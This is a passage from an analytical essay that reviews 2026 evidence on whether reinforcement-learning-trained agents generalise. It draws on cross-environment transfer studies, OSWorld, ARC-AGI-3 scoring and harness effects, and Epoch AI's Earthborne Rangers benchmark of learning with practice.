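The untrained model's score varies by more than 12 points between papers, presumably because the teams ran the test differently, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Still, using more environments did not bring an obviously larger gain. Xu and colleagues found diminishing returns even between 50 and 85 environments. They attribute their efficiency to careful checking and to requests that sound more like a person's, with details left implicit, although rewriting requests this way added at most one point in their own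 comparison. On τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, their trained model did worse than the untrained one at all three sizes they tried, with the 8B model falling from 21.9 to 13.2 per cent. Dong and colleagues' 8B model improved on the same tasks, from 18.0 to 50.9 per cent, so the decline probably came from how Xu and colleagues trained their models rather than from using generated environments.

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, found a similar limit with coding problems. Training on 81,000 real problems was little better than training on 25,000. Training on the 25,000 plus 20,000 generated problems gave better results than training on the 81,000 on most of the coding measures. Generated problems inspired by random code worked better than variations on the real ones. The variety of problems mattered as well as the number, as in Raventós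 and colleagues' regression experiment.

People outside the project designed Agent-World's tests, so these tests measure transfer better than AdA's held-out tasks, which all took place in XLand, where AdA had trained. But the tests still resemble Agent-World's training. In both, a model reads descriptions of tools, calls the tools and receives structured replies, and a program or another model can judge the result soon afterwards. Some of the training themes also came from MCP servers, and MCP-Mark tests models on MCP servers for services such as GitHub and Notion.

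Song and colleagues checked whether this kind of resemblance explained their results. They ranked their environments by how closely the topics and tools matched those in BFCL, then trained one model by imitation on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. Both models clearly outperformed the untrained model, by almost the same amount. So the models were learning something more general than how to use particular applications, although even the least similar half consisted of databases with tools.

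Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish new tasks in a familiar environment from environments with new rules, where the available actions, their effects, or what the agent observes may differ. They argue that only variety in the rules prepares an agent for unfamiliar worlds, and they count EnvScaler's applications as new environments because the tools differ. That is fair, but the differences are modest, since in most business software an agent finds the right record, checks a rule and makes a change. Agent-World shows that a model can learn to do this in applications it has never seen, which is valuable for office work but well short of general adaptability.

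### Training in one environment and testing in another

Two studies from 2026 tested transfer between environments that have much less in common. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on one environment at a time. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA requires a model to answer questions with a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items as in the game Minecraft, ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, and BabyAI takes place on a small grid. These are the scores of the model with seven billion parameters:

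| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

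Training in one environment raised the score there by an average of 41 points and scores in the other environments by an average of 3.4. Of the 20 scores in other environments, 15 went up and five went down. The largest gain was on WebShop after training on SearchQA. The model improved because it had learned to search for the key details and pick them out of the results, whereas the untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search bar.

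The largest loss was also on WebShop, where training on BabyAI cut the score by almost two thirds. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to rely on this list and could not choose valid actions without it. Like Wang and colleagues' networks with the linked levers, it depended on something that was true only in training. Further training on BabyAI also lowered the WebShop score of a model already trained on TextCraft, from 38.3 to 23.0.

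The trained agents also seemed overconfident. In every environment, Xi and colleagues classed more than a tenth of the errors as confirmation bias, in which an agent sticks to its first idea and fails to check it. This casts some doubt on the hope that RL teaches agents to check their ideas, at least when the training is this narrow.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got worse results with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck). The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first trained it to imitate expert attempts there and its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. They then applied RL in one environment at a time.

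| RL in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All 12 scores in other environments fell. When the team started from a model with only a little RL training on WebShop, four of the six comparable scores fell and two rose slightly. Training that model on Sokoban cut its WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0.

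The two studies used different models, but how much practice the models had already had may explain more of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues' models had no special practice in these environments, so they could improve just by learning how to act over many steps. Liu and colleagues' model had already had some practice and could lose what it had learned. Skills seem to last better after thorough practice. When Xi and colleagues trained a model fully on WebShop and then on TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Liu and colleagues likewise found that imitation training protected skills in the environments it covered, but performance on Sokoban, which it didn't cover, became more fragile.

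Models kept more of their other skills after RL in SciWorld or Sokoban, whose descriptions contain a lot of information and whose tasks need long plans. They kept the least after ALFWorld, whose descriptions are about half as long as Sokoban's. Realism did not help, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less harm than training on ALFWorld's realistic chores. The team also trained for longer on Sokoban, until the model had gained more there than the other model had on ALFWorld, and the order stayed the same.

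Four environments are too few to establish what makes a good training environment, so Liu and colleagues tested part of the explanation. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as the colour of a wall. The combined score in the other environments improved in all six comparisons. After training on WebShop with these distractions, the model scored 25.8 on ALFWorld, compared with 17.0 without them and 21.9 before any RL. This remedy takes little effort, and the results support the optimists' argument for variety.

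Reasoning in words mattered even more in some cases. Liu and colleagues trained some models to act without first writing out their reasoning. This made a fairly small difference on ALFWorld itself, but on WebShop the ALFWorld-trained model scored 1.0 per cent without reasoning and 30.5 per cent with it. This is some evidence that language helps preserve general skills through narrow training, which the AdA experiments could not have shown.

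Neither study tests the optimists' full claim, which is about training on very many environments at once. Xi and colleagues trained a model on all five together, with good results, but this left no held-out environment to test it on. A more informative experiment would use a large collection of environments as different from one another as Sokoban and WebShop, and increase the number used in training step by step, as Dong and colleagues did with business software.

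### Computer use and copied websites

Many applications have no convenient tools for a model to call, so it has to look at the screen and use a mouse and keyboard as a person would. Computer use is a good test of Patel's argument about replay, because a live website is hard to practice on repeatedly. Nobody can restore the site to its earlier state after each attempt, so a thousand copies of a model cannot all buy the last ticket to the same concert. The site may also change between attempts or block automated visitors.

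The companies instead train agents on copies of shops and office programs. They run these copies on their own machines with invented customers, and can reset them to the same state as often as training requires. The copies are not always complete. Zhang and colleagues note that InfiniteWeb, a system that generates websites for training, checks only the parts of a site that its tasks need. An agent that tries an unexpected route may find that it doesn't work, and could learn to explore less than it should on a real site.

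Scores have risen quickly since developers began using such methods. OSWorld, the best-known test, consists of 369 tasks on a virtual desktop computer that testers can reset. Anthropic's Claude scored 14.9 per cent in 2024, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026). The AI news site gentic.news gives 62.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, on a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, shows that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0 per cent and the best system built around a model had reached 90.2. People score 72.4 per cent, according to gentic.news.

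OSWorld 2.0 is harder and gives partial credit for unfinished work. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 46.7 per cent with a limit of 150 steps. OpenAI later reported 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes per task, and 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes. The highest score on Steel.dev's leaderboard is 77.9 per cent, for Claude Fable 5.1 with up to 500 steps and some changes to the tasks and grading. Progress has clearly been fast, though the differences in settings make its exact rate uncertain. However, Claude Fable 5.1 completed only 41.7 per cent of the tasks in full, and a form with one wrong field may be no better to an employer than an unfinished one.

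These results support Patel's account of how RL works, but they are also evidence that computer use isn't a lasting exception to RL's progress. The obstacle was the difficulty of replaying tasks, and engineers largely removed it by building copies of websites. This works because a website, unlike an election or a negotiation, is a program that another program can imitate closely. It's unclear from the public scores how much of the improvement came from the copies and how much from better models in general. OSWorld can also be reset, so it doesn't measure how well the skill carries over to live sites.

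### Whether better environments will speed up progress

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argued against expecting AI to improve much faster than before because environments can be copied and generated cheaply. He was answering people who thought that companies had so far trained on poor environments and that performance would jump once they had good ones. Greenblatt agreed that environments would get better and that this would matter a good deal, but he thought better environments had already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Further improvement would therefore help continue the existing trend. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks like a turning point to the people working on it. He thought that perhaps two advances in 20 years, deep learning at scale and large-scale pretraining,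 had clearly broken the trend.

Greenblatt argued that even if the companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, more work on them would produce a jump only if they were a much better use of money than anything else the companies were doing. He saw little public evidence of that, and the effort would have to come from other work that was nearly as useful. He didn't expect a jump from fixing bungled training runs either. He thought the companies would probably always bungle runs to some extent, because each is larger than the last, and that even a fourfold gain in effective computing power would be worth only about half a year of progress. He also doubted that OpenAI's reported advance in checking mathematical proofs would do much for software engineering, where results are already easy to test.

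The strongest objection is that models will build environments for themselves, so that each generation trains a better one. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. He guessed that models would be doing most of the work on high-quality environments in about three years. Agent-World appeared sooner, and an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did nearly all of the work of building its environments. But those environments are simple, and the models trained in them were much smaller than the one that built them, so the experiment doesn't show that a leading model can improve itself this way. That may still be possible, because RL needs only occasional success and a model can often check a solution that it seldom finds.

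Greenblatt also calculated that a billion dollars would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or ten million at $100 each. He estimated that the computing for RL on one hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000, so it could make sense to spend a similar amount on building the task. At such prices, companies can afford to keep adding environments for years.

His forecast doesn't depend on how well RL transfers. If skills transfer widely, each new environment improves performance on many kinds of work, but even if they transfer only a little, a company can make steady progress by building environments for one kind of work after another, as Patel described in his complaint about the supply chain. Steady improvement on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of general adaptability, especially when companies can build environments that resemble the benchmarks.

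## ARC-AGI-3: working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

The agents in the software experiments always knew their goal, such as getting a customer a cheaper room or making a test pass. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how efficiently machines learn, released it in March 2026. Leading models scored almost nothing that spring, but by September one of them needed fewer moves than the typical person who finished the same levels.

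### What the player sees

The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on ideas the designers expect any player to have, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals.

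Each game has several levels. The first works as a tutorial, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones, so a player who got through level two by luck will probably be stuck by level five. The designers also checked that each game was new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

ARC Prize has made 25 of the games public and keeps the other 110 private for testing. The private games are harder and mostly use different rules, so they are a stricter test of transfer than AdA's held-out tasks.

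ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, giving each person only one attempt at a game. The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. But only 42 per cent of attempts at the public games (145 of 342) ended in a complete solution. Success varied by game, from all ten players on one to two of 14 on another.

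### How the scoring works

A player's score depends on the number of actions, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains. Reasoning and tool calls cost nothing. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (With an even number of people, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two.) A model that completes the level in *a* actions scores

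*s* = (*h*/*a*)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. Suppose the baseline is 30 actions and a model takes 40. Its score is (30/40)² = 0.56, or 56 per cent. If it takes 60 actions, it scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number, so the slowest possible success earns 4 per cent.

The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level five counts five times as much as level one. A model that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7 per cent. The overall score is the average across games.

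The scoring therefore measures sample efficiency within a session, which is close to what Patel says models lack. The baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. But the scoring does not account for the cost of running the model. The best run of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model released in September, cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

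### From below 1 per cent to the human baseline

The table shows scores on private games. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a record of earlier steps. The standard harness is ARC Prize's own. The last column shows scores when the model uses its developer's software for managing memory.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's own memory management |
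|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal's (2026) report on the foundation's annual results, *ARC Prize 2026*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the most widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8, used scores from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7, which is still a very large increase for models released so close together.

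ARC Prize also compared Astra with people level by level, using a run at maximum reasoning effort that scored 98.6 per cent. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought a model might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person. In practice, once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people.

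### How Astra played

As it played, Astra kept notes in a compact notation that it made up for each game. In one game, coloured mechanisms could extend, retract and rotate. Astra numbered the colours and recorded the length of each mechanism, the direction of a central hub, and the screen coordinates of the button that worked each control. It then wrote plans as ordered lists of changes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize had seen other models take notes, but Astra's were more precise and packed in more information.

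These notes are a symbolic model of the game, which describes it as objects and rules instead of pictures. With such a model, a player can work out the result of a move without making it. This probably explains much of Astra's efficiency, since the scoring counts only the moves actually made.

Astra went further when it could run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth program checked the predictions against what happened on the screen. Xi and colleagues' narrowly trained agents often lacked this habit of checking. The human testers had no such tools, so this version of the test does not compare Astra fairly with people.

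Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he welcomed the symbolic models and called Astra's success impressive, but said the key question of how robust the ability is was still unanswered.

### Why keeping its reasoning mattered

Language models like Astra reason in private text before they reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded this text after every move. The model could see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the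 record holds at most 42 screens. On a long level, the model would lose the record of its early experiments, which may have been the ones that revealed the rules.

OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. With these two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

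The effect on Astra was even larger, as its scores at different levels of reasoning effort show.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With OpenAI's settings, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning turned off, when there was presumably little private text to keep. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from keeping the older record.

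The score with memory is the better measure of whether Astra can learn within a session. The human players also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize had good reasons for using a minimal harness, since a helpful one can contain the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness built by researchers who had studied three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain no advice about games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products.

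The standard harness tests whether a model can write down what it will need later, which is close to the situation in Patel's saxophone story. Although Astra lost more than a third of its score under this handicap, it still scored 62.7 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 81.2 per cent. Good notes can therefore convey more than Patel's story suggests, at least when the model is learning a set of rules that can be put into words.

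Notes can also work for smaller systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses an open Qwen model and runs on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition without training on the test games.

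### Whether varied training was the cause

These results refute the claim that language models can't adapt efficiently to new systems of rules. ARC Prize itself argued something similar in the spring, writing in *ARC-AGI-3* that models "remain bound to task-specific training" and can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback. The games need almost no outside knowledge, and a model sees no score while it plays, only which level it has reached.

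It's harder to say what made Astra so much better than its predecessors. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, RL and alignment together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from RL in many environments, as optimists would like to believe. Astra's memory for long texts also improved. On a test of picking out the right item from among similar ones in a text of more than half a million tokens, it scored 96.3 per cent, compared with 73.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That alone might help a good deal in a game where the important clue came 200 moves earlier.

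OpenAI has published little that would separate these causes. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for European regulators, says that OpenAI and its suppliers create data for "a wide variety of tasks", and that OpenAI generates synthetic data where real data is scarce. The summary lists no RL environments or games. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers RL in one general paragraph, which says that models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

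Astra may also have trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could generate large numbers of lookalikes and train on them, and ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier tests. Those tests used grids of numbers that stood for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code or mentioned the test. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss lookalike games. OpenAI states that its changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this refers to the two memory settings, not the training. OpenAI gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, after the public games came out, so the model could have read about them, but it could not have learned the rules of the private games that way.

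If Astra had trained on similar games, the result would be narrower but still a case of adaptation, because Astra would still have had to work out each private game's rules from a few dozen moves, as AdA did in XLand. It would remain unclear how far the ability extends beyond puzzle games. Raventós and colleagues' regression experiment also suggests that enough variety within one family of tasks can shift a model from recognising old tasks to solving new ones.

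A direct test would use RL to train several copies of one pretrained model, each in a different number of environments with no puzzle games among them, and then have them all play the private games. The open projects with generated business software ran experiments like this, but with small models and tests that resembled the training. Frieder discloses far more than OpenAI does, and he too credits a combination of choices rather than any single one.

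If RL turns out to be responsible, Patel's distinction between grindable and non-grindable domains will matter less than he thought. A model can't grind a test game, because it sees the game only once. But a company can train the model to learn new games by having it replay thousands of others as often as the company likes. The question for politics or business is then whether training in other domains can teach a model to learn an unfamiliar one, even if that one can't be replayed.

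### Fixed rules and quick answers

ARC Prize declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person can. It pointed out that its games are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals. Determinism makes learning easier because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one well-chosen experiment can settle a question. Outside such games, a manager who changes a price and sees sales rise can't be sure that the price was the reason.

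The games also give quick feedback, since the result of a move appears at once and the median human attempt lasted only 7.4 minutes. The guards in the maze keep to fixed patrols even after a player has worked them out, whereas a business rival might adapt. Marcus expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and nothing in the ARC-AGI-3 results contradicts that.

Each person or model also plays each game only once, so the scores cannot show whether a model that has finished a game would play it better a second time.

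## Earthborne Rangers: getting better at one game with practice

In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI published its first results from a test of whether models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness by playing cards. Leading models played it up to 30 times in a row without improving. About five months later, newer models were improving almost as much as people did.

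### How a run works

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains the choice of game. The game is obscure, so a model is unlikely to know good strategies from its training. It consists almost entirely of cards and needs little spatial reasoning, so weak image recognition is unlikely to explain a poor result. The player has to build a deck before setting out and then play it well each turn, which takes both planning and tactics. An experienced human player needs two to four hours to play the part Epoch uses, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master it.

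That part is the first five days of a 20- to 25-day campaign. In those five days, a player can achieve up to 21 objectives, which include completing missions, unlocking rewards and triggering certain events. Epoch gives the agent the rules, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but the agent has to discover the objectives itself.

In a standard run, the agent plays the game ten times in a row. Epoch tells it that it can use the first eight playthroughs to explore and that only the last two count. Its score is the better of those two. Ten playthroughs produce more text than the model can work from at once, so the software replaces the record with a summary whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens (later for Anthropic's Claude Fable models). This happens several times in each playthrough. The model's weights don't change, and the agent keeps specific information mainly in a folder of notes that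 it can read and edit.

The test therefore measures whether an agent can keep knowledge as well as gain it. An agent that learns something in its second playthrough has to write it down, then find and apply it in the tenth, long after the original record has gone. This is a small version of Patel's saxophone story, although the notes last only for one run.

### Separating improvement from starting skill

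A high score in the tenth playthrough may only mean that the model was good at the game from the start. The relevant quantity is the learning gain, which is a system's performance with earlier experience minus the same system's performance without it. Epoch calls its version the learning score. It compares the full run with a separate run in which the agent gets only two playthroughs. If the agent achieves *s₉* and *s₁₀* objectives in the last two playthroughs of the full run, and *t₁* and *t₂* in the short run, the learning score is

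*L* = max(*s₉*, *s₁₀*) − max(*t₁*, *t₂*),

averaged over several runs of each kind.

Suppose, for example, that a model achieves 6 and 7 objectives in the short run, and 12 and 10 at the end of the full run. Its learning score is 12 − 7 = 5 objectives, or nearly a quarter of the 21. A second model that achieved 15 objectives in both kinds of run would be the better player, but its learning score would be zero.

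Epoch compares the end of each full run with a short run in which it tells the agent to score as high as possible immediately. The beginning of the full run would be a misleading baseline, because an agent that knows its first eight playthroughs don't count may sensibly spend them on risky experiments, so its early scores could be well below what it can do. Using the better of two playthroughs on both sides also keeps the comparison fair, since the better of two results tends to be higher than a single one even if the player has learned nothing.

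The subtraction also removes most of the effect of anything a model read about the game during training, because that knowledge should raise its score in both kinds of run. However, the method hides fast learning. The agent can learn from the first playthrough of the short run before it plays the second, and that improvement counts as part of its starting level, so a model that learned everything in one playthrough would have a learning score of zero. AdA improved most between its first and second attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, which was so efficient in ARC Prize's puzzle games, may also learn a lot the first time it plays a new game.

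### No improvement in July

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results, from before Epoch introduced the learning score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played up to 30 times, with only the last six playthroughs counting. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player achieved. Even so, Epoch expected the models to do better on a first attempt than many inexperienced people. The newer models did modestly better than those of a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

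The models' main tactical weakness was handling fatigue, the game's form of damage. When creatures or obstacles harm the player, cards move from the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A careful player deals with these threats, using few resources, before pursuing an objective. The models often went straight for the objective and took the damage.

| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
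|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The last column matches the formula 24/(1 + *f*), where 24 is the deck size, *f* is the fatigue per round, and the 1 is presumably the card a player draws each round. By this formula, lowering fatigue from 2.1 to 0.6 nearly doubles the time available for objectives. A model that learned only to lower fatigue should therefore have improved a great deal, but none did.

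The models also explored too little. Epoch sorts decks into 32 broad types and estimates that the strongest deck may allow a score twice as high as the weakest. Although most of their playthroughs were free for experiments, the models used their favourite type at least half the time, and in one case every time. Claude Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as some older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro even ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

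These failures may have occurred because the models didn't work out the right lessons, or because they couldn't play well even when they knew them. Epoch tested this by giving them a guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, which left the models well short of the expert. This suggests that applying the lessons was a large part of the difficulty. Epoch later wrote a more specific guide with step-by-step instructions, which helped more. Part of the problem was therefore probably that the first guide left too much for the models to work out.

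Epoch interpreted the results as evidence that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", which is close to Patel's view. It also warned that a better set-up might reveal abilities its tests missed. A few informal trials with code execution and with the companies' own coding software made no significant difference.

### Whether the test held the models back

Epoch hired Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to examine the test in July. The auditors thought the game was "extremely well constructed", but were much more critical of it as a test of continual learning. They found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors thought the test was failing to bring out what the models could do. They suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before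 each summary, and giving them many more playthroughs.

Epoch AI turned down most of this advice. In its reply, it says that keeping good notes without a reminder, and coping when the record disappears, are part of the ability it wants to measure. It tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them in September because they cost much more and made little difference. Epoch conceded that the test probably doesn't show the most that models could learn.

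Epoch's choice makes sense for testing whether a model will learn on a job without special help. But the settings had large effects, which weakened the July result as evidence of what models could not do. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or about 2.8 objectives, when the software summarised the record at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the working text was nearly full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the early summaries. These differences are about as large as the learning scores most leading models had reached by October. The same choice makes later successes more convincing, because those models improved without the help the auditors had recommended.

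### One powerful card, then broader improvement

GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped in September. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's summary of that researcher's work, Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card that let it avoid most of the problems with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had played the same card, but none had exploited it as fully.

Epoch banned the card on 22 September and removed every mention of it from the agents' reference material. It acknowledged that the strategy was legitimate and that its best human player had used it, but it wanted to measure skill at the whole game rather than discovery of "one weird trick". It checked that several other leading models scored about the same without the card. The ban is reasonable for a test of all-round play, though people also learn from practice to notice when one tool is far better than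 the rest. Astra's perfect scores don't show whether it discovered the card's potential in the sixth playthrough, which would be learning, or saw it while reading the rules, which would mean that the jump was in starting skill.

The learning scores give clearer evidence. In July they were indistinguishable from zero or negative, which Epoch attributes to poor notes. By October, in one of Epoch's settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained between two and three. Opus 5.5 gained more from its own experience than the July models had gained from an expert's first guide, though the comparison is rough because Epoch changed its scoring in between. Epoch observed that more capable models took better notes and had higher learning scores.

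Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* then reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5's earlier gain doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since it came from only one setting. Neon was new in mid-November, when Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it third on a general index of ability, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Astra is not among Ou's three models, perhaps because a strong player has less room to improve, or because Epoch had not yet tested it.

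### How people learned the same game

Epoch collected its human results between 15 July and 15 August 2026. It recruited 15 people through the personal and professional networks of the test's creators and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25 per cent for reaching 10 objectives and 50 per cent for reaching 15. Two dropped out, leaving 13. They used a text interface to the same game software as the agents, with nearly the same information, and Epoch strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. They had ten playthroughs, but could stop early if they announced beforehand that the next two would count.

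Epoch measured people's learning by subtracting the better of their first two scores from the better of their last two. It couldn't use the same method as for models, where it can start a fresh copy for the short run, because a person who has played the game can't become a beginner again.

This may exaggerate how much people learned, because they knew that their first attempts wouldn't count. Suppose a player could have achieved 6 objectives at the start but achieved only 4 because they were exploring, and later reached 11. Epoch's method would record a gain of 7, but the true improvement would be 5. Epoch replies that beginners would have scored low anyway, and that it found nobody treating the early playthroughs as throwaways when it reviewed the game records.

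Other differences may work in the opposite direction. Some participants already knew Earthborne Rangers, so they probably had less to learn. People also played before Epoch banned the powerful card, whereas its standard test for newer models excludes it. With only 13 people, recruited through the creators' own networks, "almost as much as humans" is only a rough comparison. But the models went from no measurable learning in July to learning of the same order as a person's, and that change is too large for these problems to explain away.

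### Slay the Spire and improvement between models

Progress on Slay the Spire, a video game that also involves building a deck of cards, shows why it matters to separate learning from starting skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from Epoch's SpireClimb test, which uses the game. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98 per cent. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 per cent and Astra 17 per cent, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. The original game is nearly ten years old, so the models learned a lot about it in training. Epoch therefore tested them on the 2026 sequel as well, and Astra won 35 per cent of runs at its hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. This suggests that the improvement wasn't only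 due to remembered advice. But the improvement was from one model to the next. A model could win 98 per cent of its runs without playing the last any better than the first, so these results don't count against Patel.

### Arguing from a current failure

Epoch's July report was careful and, as far as anyone knows, right about the models it tested, but its headline was out of date within about five months. Anyone who cited it that summer to show that language models can't learn from practice would have been wrong by winter. A failed test is good evidence about the models tested, but concluding that later models will also fail requires a reason to think the cause will persist.

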